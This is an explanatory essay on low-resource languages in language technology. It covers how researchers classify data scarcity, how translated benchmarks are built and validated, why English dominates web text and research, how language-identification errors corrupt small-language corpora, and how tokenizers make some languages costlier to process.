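# Low-resource languages in language technology and what translated benchmarks can do for them

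## What is a low-resource language, and what does a benchmark do?

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, labelled data or software to build language technology from, however many people speak it. High-resource languages, such as English, Chinese and Spanish, have plenty of all three. Labelled data are examples to which people have attached the answer a program should give, such as film reviews marked favourable or unfavourable. Language technology is software that works with human language, including machine translation, speech recognition, spelling checkers, search engines and, since the early 2020s, chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers build most of it by training programs on examples. A large language model, the kind of program behind the chatbots, first learns to predict the next piece of a text from an enormous collection of writing. This method works best in languages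 with a great deal of digital text, and only a few of the world's more than 7,000 languages have that much.

Developers also need to find out how well a program works in a language. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers, to score and compare models. Most languages lack benchmarks too. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) checked nine multilingual benchmarks against a list of 8,168 languages and found only 210 in any of them.

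### Speakers, status, endangerment and data

A language can be small, marginal or dying without being short of data, though people loosely call all three kinds low-resource. The three conditions also differ from one another. Size is the number of speakers. Minority status depends on the other languages of a country. Basque is a minority language in Spain, while Icelandic, with fewer speakers, is the majority language of Iceland. Endangerment concerns a language's future, and linguists judge it by changes in the number of speakers and in the use of the language, as Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages* explains. The clearest case is a language that parents no longer pass on to their children.

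Icelandic has only about 350,000 native speakers. Software companies have little to gain from such a small market, so in 2017 the Icelandic government decided to pay for the technology itself. *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2019–2023* (Nikulásdóttir, Guðnason et al., 2020) puts the budget at around 14 million euros, or about 40 euros per native speaker. The money went to text collections, speech recognition, speech synthesis, machine translation, and spelling and grammar checking, all under open licences. *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (Government Offices of Iceland, 2024) proposed at least 200 million krónur a year to continue the work. A national AI centre is to follow, worth about 1.4 billion krónur, half of it from a European grant. The University of Iceland names the Icelandic language as one of the centre's main concerns.

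*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) counts 22 million speakers of Amharic, which is spoken in Ethiopia, and 18 million of Swahili. *FineWeb2* (2025), a large collection of cleaned web text in languages other than English, has 240 million words of Amharic, 570 million of Swahili and 1.7 billion of Icelandic. Icelandic has seven times as much text as Amharic but about a sixtieth as many speakers. For English, EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* estimates 11.5 trillion words of comparable text, nearly 50,000 times the Amharic figure.

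Counts of finished software show the same mismatch. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, had 10. Chittagonian, with 13 million, had one. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, had as many as Igbo, with 31 million, mostly in Nigeria. The languages with the most models are nearly all official languages of states or international bodies, supported by administrations, schools and publishers.

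A rank correlation can measure how closely languages' numbers of speakers and resources are related. It compares the orders in which two scores put the same things, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the exact reverse. The common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of things and d is the difference between the two ranks of each. The order of the three languages above is Amharic, Swahili, Icelandic by number of speakers and the reverse by amount of web text. The differences in rank are 2, 0 and 2, and their squares add up to 8, so the correlation is −1.

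Those three examples are hand-picked. Across all languages with known speaker numbers, Massoud and Ahmadi found a rank correlation of 0.456 between the number of speakers and their own index of resources. The correlation between that index and a 13-level scale of endangerment, on which a higher level is worse, was −0.445. So languages that have more speakers and are less endangered tend to have more resources, but there are many exceptions.

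Some of the exceptions are minority languages that do well. Catalan has 8.3 billion words in *FineWeb2*, almost fifteen times as many as Swahili. An endangered language can also have more digital support than one that is not endangered, as Cherokee and Kalaallisut show in Nigatu and colleagues (2024), *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*. Cherokee is endangered, and only about 2,000 of the 300,000 people of the Cherokee Nation speak it. Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, has about 50,000 speakers and is not endangered. Yet Cherokee is one step higher on a five-step scale of digital support.

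### Joshi's six classes

In the best-known attempt to sort languages by data alone, Joshi and colleagues placed nearly 2,500 languages on two axes, labelled and unlabelled data. For labelled data, they counted the datasets listed for each language in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium in the United States and the European Language Resources Association. For unlabelled data, meaning plain text with no answers attached, they counted Wikipedia pages. The languages fell into six groups.

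| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | What the languages have | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | almost nothing of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | a small set of labelled data | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | much unlabelled text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew |
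| 4 | Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | nearly as much unlabelled text as class 5, less labelled data | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | plenty of both | English, Spanish |

The top two classes contain 25 languages, 1% of the total, with 4.1 billion speakers. The bottom three contain 2,432 languages with 2.3 billion speakers. The term "low-resource" has no fixed upper limit. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) puts most low-resourced languages in classes 0 to 3, while *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at class 2.

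Counting datasets is a crude measure, because a dataset of a few hundred sentences counts as much as one of several million. Joshi and colleagues used it because different tasks have no smaller unit in common. A translation system needs millions of sentence pairs, a question-answering system needs perhaps 100,000 examples, and researchers measure speech in hours. The classes also date from 2020, before today's chatbots, when Wikipedia was a standard training text for multilingual models. Developers have since moved to text from the whole web, and *Natural language processing for African languages* argues that the unlabelled axis should change to reflect this.

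### Newer measures, and a quarrel about the word

*BYOL* (2026) takes up that idea and sorts languages only by how many words of web text they have. A language with up to 5 million words is extremely low-resource, up to 2 billion is low, up to 100 billion is medium, and anything above that is high. By the counts in FineWeb2, Amharic, Swahili, Icelandic and Tamil are all in the low tier. Icelandic is close to the upper limit, and so is Tamil, which has 1.9 billion words and tens of millions of speakers. A language at the top of this tier has 400 times as much text as one at the bottom.

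Massoud and Ahmadi's index scores each of 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 instead of sorting them into classes. The score combines counts of text collections, models, benchmarks, parallel texts (the same text in two languages), grammars and dictionaries. Almost three-quarters of the languages score below 10. The scores broadly agree with the older classes. When two languages come from different classes, the one from the higher class scores higher in 96% of pairs. But scores within class 0 alone range from 0 to 60. About half of the languages in class 0 have at least one digital resource, and roughly two-fifths have only a grammar or a dictionary.

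The index also has weaknesses, since it records whether a resource exists but not how good it is, and it depends on which language developers file their data under. Malay, with some 250 million speakers under the broadest count, scores only 24, largely because developers file data for the Malay group of languages under Indonesian, which ranks eleventh in the world. Occhini and colleagues propose an index called EQUATE, which adds speakers' internet access and economic conditions to show which communities could build language technology but have not yet done so.

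Other researchers object to the term itself. Hämäläinen (2021), in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, complains that the field never defined it and that authors apply it to almost any language except English, sometimes to make a dull paper look important. Hämäläinen is a native speaker of Finnish, a fairly small language, and would not call it low-resourced. A later count by Massoud and Ahmadi supports the complaint. In the titles and abstracts of research papers, they found the label, or a near synonym, applied to 1,073 languages, which range from a few hundred speakers to more than a billion.

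Nigatu and colleagues read 150 papers to find out what researchers mean by "low-resource". Some meant a lack of money or political standing. Others meant a lack of speakers, linguists or programmers, or of datasets, grammars and software. All of these uses involved the question of how much say a community has over the technology that outsiders build for it. The differences matter because each lack needs a different remedy. More data might help Kalaallisut, which children learn at school, a good deal, but it will not give Cherokee more young speakers. Nigatu and colleagues therefore recommend narrower terms, such as "low-web resource" for a language with little text online and "expert-constrained" for one that few researchers work on. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues that "low-resourced" is better than "low-resource" because it describes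 a state that can change rather than a property of the language.

The objections are fair, and they are reasons to doubt any single ranking of the world's languages. They apply less to the narrow sense of "low-resource", a shortage of digital material, which is the sense that matters for building and testing software.

### How a benchmark works

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a way of scoring it that together represent some ability of interest. The simplest kind is multiple choice. An item might be the question "Which country has Ankara as its capital?" with the options Greece, Turkey, Egypt and Iran. The answer recorded as correct, called the key, is Turkey. A program gives the model the question and options, then compares its choice with the key. Accuracy is the percentage of items on which the two match.

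A model that guesses blindly on a multiple-choice test will still get some items right. Its average score, called the chance level, is 25% with four options per item and 50% with two. MMLU is an English test in 57 school and professional subjects, and many tests in other languages are based on it. It has four options per item, so a score of 27% is almost no evidence of knowledge. Scores from guessing vary more on shorter tests. On 900 four-option items, guessing will score between about 22% and 28% nineteen times out of twenty, while on 100 items the range is roughly 17% to 33%.

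Scores from tests with different chance levels need adjusting before anyone compares them. The usual adjustment subtracts the chance level from the score, then divides by the difference between a perfect score and the chance level. In one trial in *FineWeb2*, a model trained on Turkish web text scored 31.5% on Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, and 60.7% on XCOPA, a test of everyday cause and effect with two. The adjusted scores are about 9 and 21 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, so the model did less well on XCOPA than 60.7% might suggest.

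### Where a test in another language comes from

A benchmark for Swahili or Icelandic can be translated, native or synthetic. People or machines create a translated benchmark by translating items from another language, usually English. Native speakers or other authors write the items of a native benchmark directly in the target language. A language model or another program generates the items of a synthetic benchmark.

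Translation is the most common way to make a multilingual benchmark. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 51 multilingual benchmarks, made up of 242 datasets in 219 languages, and counted each dataset once for every language it covers. By that count, 56% of the material was translated from English, 36% was native and 8% was partially adapted. They did not count synthetic items separately, but Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 31% used a model to write at least some of the items.

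Icelandic has all three kinds of benchmark. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) describes the two public leaderboards that rank models on Icelandic. Their tests include English reasoning puzzles that people translated and adapted to Iceland, machine translations of MMLU and of an American science exam, and a native test in which the model must spot grammatical errors in sentences from a collection of real Icelandic mistakes. They also include about 1,900 questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote from the Icelandic Wikipedia and that people then checked and corrected. The types mix easily because people can correct a machine's translation or a model's question, and how much they corrected may matter more than the test's label.

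### What makes a score worth believing

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as intelligence directly and must rely on tests to stand in for them. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators. The problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it would handle larger ones. Only 53% of the articles in their review offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

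Translation can also make a benchmark less valid. In the Icelandic version of Belebele, Ingimundarson and colleagues found an item whose options were all countries or similar places and whose correct answer was Turkey. The translation used *kalkúnn*, the bird, instead of *Tyrkland*, the country. A model with good Icelandic has good reason to reject that option, while one that translates the words back into English may well pick it, so better Icelandic could lower the score on this item.

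A subtler problem is translationese, the traits that distinguish translated text from text originally written in the language. Spanish speakers, for example, normally leave out "he" and "she" when the verb makes the subject clear, but a translator working from English tends to include them. Every sentence may be correct, yet the text as a whole may not sound like something a Spanish speaker would write. A test full of such sentences measures how well a model handles translated Spanish, which may differ from how well it handles text originally written in Spanish.

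One way to check a translated test is to give the same models a native test as well and compute the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. If five models come out in the same order except that the first and second change places, the correlation is 0.9. This is useful to a developer who wants to pick the best of the five, but it doesn't measure the level of the scores. If every model scores 20 percentage points higher on the translated test than on the native one, the rank correlation is still 1. A clinic therefore can't use it to judge whether even the best model is good enough to use with patients in Amharic.

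## Why does English dominate the resources of language technology?

About 1.5 billion people speak English, less than a fifth of the world's population, and most of them learned it as a second language. English accounts for a much larger share of digital text, research and investment. This is partly because people write a great deal in English, but researchers' habits, funding and the software that sorts web pages by language all add to its lead.

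### The supply of text

W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* reports that English accounts for 49.6% of websites in February 2026, compared with 6.0% each for Spanish and German. The figures are rough. German drops from 6.0% in 2015 to 2.0% in 2022 and returns to 5.9% by 2026, which probably reflects changes in the method more than changes in German websites. OBDILCI's *MAIN PROJECT-ENGLISH@WEB*, a critique of these counts, argues that the method overstates English because many home pages in other languages contain some English and a broken site may show an English error message. Such mistakes could amount to around 10%, which would still leave English far ahead.

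English Wikipedia has roughly 7 million of Wikipedia's more than 60 million articles, or about a tenth. This is a smaller share than English has of the web, but article counts can make other languages look better resourced than they are, because programs have generated large numbers of near-identical entries on towns and railway stations in some small editions.

The shortage is clearest for the languages with the fewest web pages. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of web pages are a main source of training text for language models, acknowledged in a blog post that its data has always leaned towards English and asked speakers of other languages to send in website addresses (Common Crawl, 2024). Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated summary of Common Crawl's statistics, lists 122 languages that each make up less than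 0.1% of the pages in a 2026 crawl. Gujarati, which has about 65 million native speakers, accounts for one page in 8,000, and Amharic for one in 22,000. The title's total of 1.7 billion speakers is a rough estimate, because the summary has sourced speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 languages.

Translated text is also weighted towards English. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) notes that the parallel texts in HPLT v2, another large web collection, centre on English. A developer who wants to translate between two African languages will therefore find few direct examples.

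Many languages with millions of speakers have little writing online because their speakers never learned to write them at school. Occhini and colleagues cite a UNESCO estimate that 40% of the world's people lack access to education in a language they speak or understand. Many former colonies kept English, French or Portuguese for government and secondary schools. Even in Greenland, once a Danish colony, students who speak only Greenlandic (Kalaallisut) have few choices after school. In Sermitsiaq's *10 uddannelser kan gennemføres på grønlandsk alene* (2026), a minister says that people can complete ten education programmes in Greenlandic alone. People who train in Danish or English will probably write reports, manuals and web pages in that language too.

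Other languages have many speakers but are used mostly in conversation. About 3.5 million people in northern Italy and southern Switzerland speak Lombard. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) reports that they use it mainly in informal settings and have no common way of writing it. The paper lists nine competing spelling systems, and most speakers write what they hear. Inconsistent spelling makes scarce text even less useful, because a program trained on text that spells one word three ways may learn it as three rare words. Keyboards can also make spelling inconsistent. Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, is written with tone accents and dotted letters that English keyboards lack, so many people leave the marks out.

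Occhini and colleagues classed 4,772 of 6,003 languages as local, meaning that they have neither institutional use nor a developing written standard. In one of their analyses, having a Bible translation was the strongest predictor of how many models a language has. A Bible translation provides a long text and often an agreed alphabet, but translators may also have favoured languages that already had advantages.

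### Where researchers work and what they test

Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, looked up the institutions of 750 prominent authors in natural language processing, the research field behind language technology. The sample was the top 50 authors that a search engine returned for each of 15 topics. North American institutions employed 40% of the authors on technical topics and 48% of those on fairness, bias and ethics. Only two of the 750 worked in Africa, where some 2,000 languages are spoken. The percentages are approximate because they depend on how the search engine ranked authors, but a different ranking would be very unlikely to give Africa a fair share.

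The makers of benchmarks are similarly concentrated. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) examined 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that presented benchmarks covering languages other than English. Institutions in China, India, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States produced at least 40% of the benchmarks. Among these five, only China's share grew steadily, from 10.4% in 2021 to 16.4% in 2024. English was still the most frequent language, appearing nearly 1,000 times, even though the study excluded English-only benchmarks. Chinese, Spanish, French and German came next. English probably appears so often because benchmark makers translate from it or compare other languages against it.

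Wu and colleagues also found that 61.4% of the benchmarks were not translations, which seems to contradict Uppadhyay and colleagues' finding that 56% of multilingual test material came from English. The figures probably differ because Uppadhyay and colleagues count a translated benchmark once for each language it covers, which can mean dozens of times, while Wu and colleagues count it only once.

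Researchers who work on English often fail to mention it. A paper on a new way to summarise news may use only English news without saying so, while the same work on Swahili would have "Swahili" in the title. The linguist Emily Bender has urged authors always to name the language they study, advice that colleagues named the Bender rule. Bender made the case for it in a 2019 essay, *The #BenderRule: On Naming the Languages We Study and Why It Matters*. Occhini and colleagues cite the essay to help explain why published papers give an unclear picture of the field. They matched 18,183 papers to a language and found only 328 languages among them.

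The rule matters because English is a poor stand-in for other languages. English puts spaces between words, and its words change form very little. In Swahili, "I will love you" is the single word *nitakupenda*. A method that treats each word as a fixed unit can do well in English and fail in Swahili, and readers get no warning of this if a paper never mentions English.

Work on English is also easier to publish. A researcher with a new method for English can run it on established tests and compare it with many earlier results. For a language with no test, the researcher must first build one, and reviewers may then consider the result only of local interest. Tint argues that many research tasks are nearly impossible without models or datasets in a researcher's own language, and that publication incentives and reviewers' expectations keep people outside the main centres at the edge of the field.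 This is plausible, but Tint counted where authors work and did not measure the effect of the incentives.

### Money and political support

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2022) found in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* that a language's economic weight predicts how much research it receives better than its number of speakers does. A company can expect more revenue from a million Danes than from a million speakers of a language in rural Ethiopia, and richer countries have more universities to fund research that no company wants.

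Among 1,732 languages with at least one model on Hugging Face, Occhini and colleagues found that the number of speakers explained only about 30% of the variation in the number of models, with both on a logarithmic scale. The slope was 0.312, so a language with ten times as many speakers has on average only about twice as many models (10^0.312 ≈ 2.05).

In a further analysis, Occhini and colleagues combined income, education, internet access and similar conditions into one score and the amount of existing digital material into another. Each score helped predict the number of models when the other was held constant. This agrees with Blasi and colleagues, but the economic data are coarse. Occhini and colleagues placed each language at a single point on the map and used figures for the surrounding region or country, so a poor minority in a rich region looks rich. They also filled gaps with averages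 from other regions or figures from similar countries.

A country's wealth does not guarantee support for all its languages. Occhini and colleagues counted at least one model for 14.7% of Nigeria's languages, compared with 14% in the United States and 6.8% in Australia. In Finland, even very small languages such as Inari Saami have many models for their size, which they attribute to the European Union's support for minority languages. Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English are also well supported because of their academic prestige and copyright-free texts. Enthusiasm can also outweigh demand. Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, in 2013, when Somali and Igbo still had no machine translation.

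The sums that could change this are not always large. Wu and colleagues estimate that all the benchmarks in their survey together cost a little over 11 million dollars, less than Iceland spent on its first five-year programme for one language. But they assumed that each test item cost 10 cents, and a carefully written item in a language with few trained writers can cost much more.

### What filtering does to small languages

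Before developers can use a web crawl, they have to run a language identifier, a program that labels each page or line with a language, and then remove duplicates and text that looks like rubbish. The identifier's mistakes do the most damage to small languages, because the web has so much English that even a tiny fraction of it, mislabelled as a small language, can outweigh all the real text in that language.

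Even a very accurate language identifier can fill a small language's collection with pages in other languages. GlotLID, one of the best identifiers, had an average false-positive rate of 0.006% across 1,351 languages in tests by Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*. If a crawl of a billion pages contained 1,000 pages in some language, an identifier with that rate might find them all, but it would also give the same label to about 60,000 other pages. Less than 2% of the collection would then be in the right language. In practice, errors are uneven, and a language with close relatives gets far more than its share, while one with its own script is easy to recognise.

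The same tests show that identifiers do worse on ordinary web text than on clean text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues asked speakers to label lines from web pages in 109 languages, then ran eight identifiers on those lines. They scored each identifier by F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of lines given a language's label that are in that language, and R is the share of that language's lines that the identifier finds. Average F1 on the languages each identifier covers ranged from 43.5 to 79.3 out of 100. GlotLID scored 68.6, compared with 96.5 on a set of professionally translated sentences. For many small languages, developers have only religious texts to train an identifier on, so it may fail to recognise the same language in other kinds of writing, such as posts on a football forum.

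Researchers have known about the results of such errors for years. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) had volunteers check samples of about 100 lines from 205 collections, each covering one language in one of five public datasets. Fifteen samples had no correct sentences, and fewer than half the sentences were correct in 87. Quality was lowest for the small languages. In mC4, which Google used to train a multilingual model, the average language had 72% correct sentences. Weighting languages by their amount of text raised the figure to 93%, so a developer who checks only the total would see little wrong.

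Newer collections still have the problem, at least for Lombard. Signoroni and Rychlý used the same method and found that 99% of their sample from a collection of 8.7 million Lombard–English sentence pairs was unusable. In CulturaX, 93% of the sample was repetitive filler, nearly all of it computer-generated Wikipedia entries on towns and transport stops. Only 12% of the sample from HPLT 3.0, released in 2025, was correct, and much of the rest was in related languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. A set of 6,193 hand-translated sentences was almost perfect. One speaker judged samples of 100 lines, so the percentages could be off by several points, and Lombard is an unusually hard case because it has close relatives.

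*HPLT 3.0* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can fully assess the quality of so much text in hundreds of languages, and that the difficulties are often greater for low-resource and closely related languages. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) notes that *FineWeb2* is open to the same language identification errors. *FineWeb2*'s word counts for small languages may therefore include text in other languages, so the gap with English could be wider than those counts suggest.

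More labelled text could improve identifiers, but the shortage also makes that text hard to collect. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing identifiers to find pages for their volunteers to label. Some volunteers had very little to label because the identifiers had found hardly any pages in their languages.

### When machine translation becomes training data

Filtering also has to keep out bad machine translation. Software translates poorly into languages with little data. If people post these translations online and developers collect them as training text, new software learns from the mistakes of older software. The evidence is stronger for some steps in this loop than for others.

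People do post such translations. Kenneth Wehr, who managed the Greenlandic Wikipedia, found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written virtually all of its articles, many with machine translation. Wikipedia decided in 2025 to close the edition. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, an investigation by MIT Technology Review, gives estimates for other editions. Volunteers working on four African languages estimated that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the Inuktitut edition, written in an Inuit language of Canada, the magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences had portions made this way. These estimates come from people close to the problem and cover only a few of Wikipedia's more than 340 editions.

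*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) gathered 6.4 billion sentences from the web in 90 languages and grouped those that were translations of one another. Sentences in the ten languages with the most data belonged to groups of 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least. A program that estimates translation quality gave pairs from groups of two languages a score of 74.5, and pairs from groups of eight or more a score of 68.3. Text that exists in many languages also tended to be short and trivial, such as advice on how to be happy, and the English originals seemed to come from sites that earn money from advertising.

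Thompson and colleagues infer from this that machines produced most of the translations of sentences that appear in many languages, and therefore much of the web in low-resource languages. The inference is reasonable, but parts of it lack direct evidence. They tested quality only between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, none of which is a low-resource language. Their figures for the share of all sentences that had a translation cover only the 54 largest of the 90 languages. Their figure of 57.1% is the share of translated sentences that exist in at least three languages, not the share of the web that is machine translation. The web pages they studied date from 2017 to 2020. Since then, translation software has improved, and chatbots have made it much easier to publish text in a language one cannot read.

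The last step, from bad text to worse models, is the least certain. Thompson and colleagues warn that models may become less fluent and make more things up, but they did not train any models to test this. Machine-translated text may even help in some cases. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a training collection in ten languages that researchers deliberately made by machine-translating carefully chosen web text. They reasoned that a good source text would keep much of its value despite translation errors. An advertising page that a weak system translated into Greenlandic has neither a good source text nor a good translation.

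### Is the gap widening?

Occhini and colleagues argue that the gap between languages is widening exponentially. They compared archived copies of Hugging Face's language list from 2020 to 2025. English gained as many as 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four on average.

They sorted languages from most models to fewest and fitted a power law, x(k) = C / k^α, where x(k) is the number of models for the language at rank k, C is a constant and α sets how steeply the numbers fall. For roughly the first 116 languages, α was 0.89, so doubling the rank leaves about 54% as many models. For lower-ranked languages, α was 1.69, so doubling the rank leaves 31% as many. English had about ten times as many models as the power law predicts.

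The concentration holds under different ways of counting. The Gini coefficient for models per language, which is 0 when every language has the same number and approaches 1 when one language has them all, was 0.910. It rose to 0.966 when Occhini and colleagues left out multilingual models, which can each claim dozens of languages. Benchmarks are similarly concentrated. In their search of the field's main archive of papers, the chance that a language had even one benchmark fell below half at about rank 196 in the list of model counts. The search missed benchmarks published elsewhere, so the true cut-off may be somewhat lower down the list. Occhini and colleagues also point out that model counts measure effort, not quality. An English total of this size is bound to include many small variations on the same few models.

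The evidence for exponential widening is much weaker. Any list sorted from most to fewest falls, whether inequality is growing or shrinking, so the falling line that Occhini and colleagues cite doesn't support the idea that the rich get richer. The yearly gains are also inconclusive. If English went from 40,000 models to 80,000 and another language from 4 to 8, the difference between them would double while the ratio stayed the same. The paper's yearly figures for how far the counts depart from a power law with α = 1 rise from 0.417 in 2020 to 1.130 in 2023, then drop to 0.668 in 2024. A Gini coefficient for each year, calculated on the same set of languages, would be a more direct test.

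## How does scarce data make models worse, and how large is the gap now?

A language with little text is hard for a model to learn and expensive to process. The expense comes from the tokenizer, the part of the model that cuts text into units called tokens. Companies charge for a model's use by the token, and some languages need far more tokens than English to express the same thing.

### How a tokenizer cuts up a sentence

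Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, while a letter of Odia, a language of eastern India, takes three. A program searches a large sample of text for the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often and adds the joined pair to its vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, such as 200,000 tokens. In a sample that is mostly English, "t" and "h" join early, then "th" and "e", and soon most common English words are single tokens. Odia letter sequences are rare in the sample, so few join and Odia words stay split into short pieces.

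The sentence "I am going to the market today" has seven common words and takes about seven tokens. In Marathi, a language of western India written in the same Devanagari script as Hindi, it is *mi aj bajarat jat ahe*, which has five words and 17 characters. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, found that GPT-4's tokenizer needs about one token per Devanagari character, or roughly 20 for this sentence. The tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and still used for GPT-5 needs only six. The gap between the two languages is larger for longer sentences with rarer words. On 2,009 sentences professionally translated into many languages, Marathi took 82% more tokens than English even with the newer tokenizer.

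The table gives how many tokens the same sentences need in six Indian languages, as a multiple of the number needed in English. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for the country's languages.

| Language | Script | GPT-4 | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Devanagari | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Mizo | Latin | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
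| Tamil | Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia | Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | Ol Chiki | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

In 2023, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found that a text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. As *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) recounts, they also found that some European languages cost about 50% more than English, and that charging by the character would not remove the disparity. Larger vocabularies have since helped Hindi and Tamil a great deal. OpenAI's larger vocabulary did not help Santali, which has several million speakers and very little text online, but Sarvam's brought the figure for Santali down to 1.81.

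Script used to account for most of the extra tokens. Arimbur and colleagues compared the same text in native script and in Latin letters for 12 South Asian languages. On GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin version took between a quarter and about half as many tokens. On the newer one, the two versions were about equal in most of the languages. But a language written in Latin letters can still need many tokens, as Mizo does. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Yoruba needed more tokens on GPT-4o than any other language tested, including Bengali, Hindi, Tamil and Arabic. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, but its tone accents and dotted letters are rare in English text.

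### Price, speed and room for text

An average sentence in the Indian comparison took 26 tokens in English and about 131 in Odia on the GPT-4o tokenizer. Arimbur and colleagues estimated how this would affect the cost of a customer-service chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations a month on GPT-4o. At November 2026 prices, the chatbot would cost about $600 in English, $940 in Hindi and $3,000 in Odia. They assumed the length of the conversations, and that the chatbot always replies in the customer's language. The choice of model can affect the cost even more than the choice of language. On the larger Sarvam model, the Odia chatbot would cost about $54, though the researchers did not check whether its answers were as good.

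A model writes one token at a time, so a reply in Odia takes about five times as long as the same reply in English. A model also has a context window, which limits how many tokens it can take in at once. According to *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026), a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words on GPT-5's tokenizer. In Odia, the same window holds only the equivalent of about 21,000 English words. A clinic may therefore be able to give a model the whole of a long medical guideline in English but only a fifth of it in Odia.

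Somide finds that Amharic takes 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English on the same tokenizer. This overstates the gap for the same content, because one Amharic word often expresses what English needs several words to say. The comparison between tokenizers is more reliable. The Amharic figure drops to 2.5 on Google's Gemma 4, so developers can reduce the cost by choosing a model with a different tokenizer.

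### Do more tokens mean worse answers?

Bad cuts may also make a language harder to learn. Swahili *nitakupenda*, for example, consists of *ni* (I), *ta* (will), *ku* (you) and *penda* (love). If the tokenizer cuts between these parts, a model can learn each of them from thousands of other words, whereas pieces cut elsewhere mean nothing on their own. Arimbur and colleagues tested tokenizers on Hindi and Marathi words with their meaningful parts marked. At most 35% of any tokenizer's cuts inside words fell between these parts, compared with about 15% for cutting after every character.

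Languages that need more tokens tend to get worse results. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five subjects of MMLU in 16 African languages and found lower accuracy where words took more tokens. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) covered 15 models and 22 language pairs. It measured the share of each model's vocabulary used by 3,000 sentences in a language. Arabic used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in one Chinese model's vocabulary, or 1.63%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew used especially little of most vocabularies, and translations involving them scored badly. The correlation between this share and an automatic score for translation quality ranged from 0.32 to 0.72 across models.

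These are only correlations. A language with little text gets a poor tokenizer and also gives the model little to learn from, and neither study separates the two effects. Arimbur and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues, who found that fewer tokens alone do not make a better model. A better tokenizer would certainly make Odia text cheaper to process, but it is less clear how much it would improve the model's answers.

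### Many languages in one model

A model stores what it learns about all its languages in the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If nearly every training example is in English, nearly every adjustment improves the model's English, and some undo what it has learned about other languages.

Developers can make up for this by training the model on small languages more often. A common formula chooses a language with a probability proportional to p^α, where p is its share of the text and α is between 0 and 1. The model trains on each language in proportion to its text when α = 1, and on all languages equally when α = 0. Conneau and colleagues used α = 0.3 in 2020 for XLM-RoBERTa, a model that covers 100 languages. At that setting, a model that had 50,000 times as much English text as Amharic, roughly the ratio on the web, would train on English only about 26 times as often (50,000^0.3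 ≈ 26). But it would then train on each Amharic page about 1,900 times as often as each English page, and a model trained on the same pages too often memorises them instead of learning the language.

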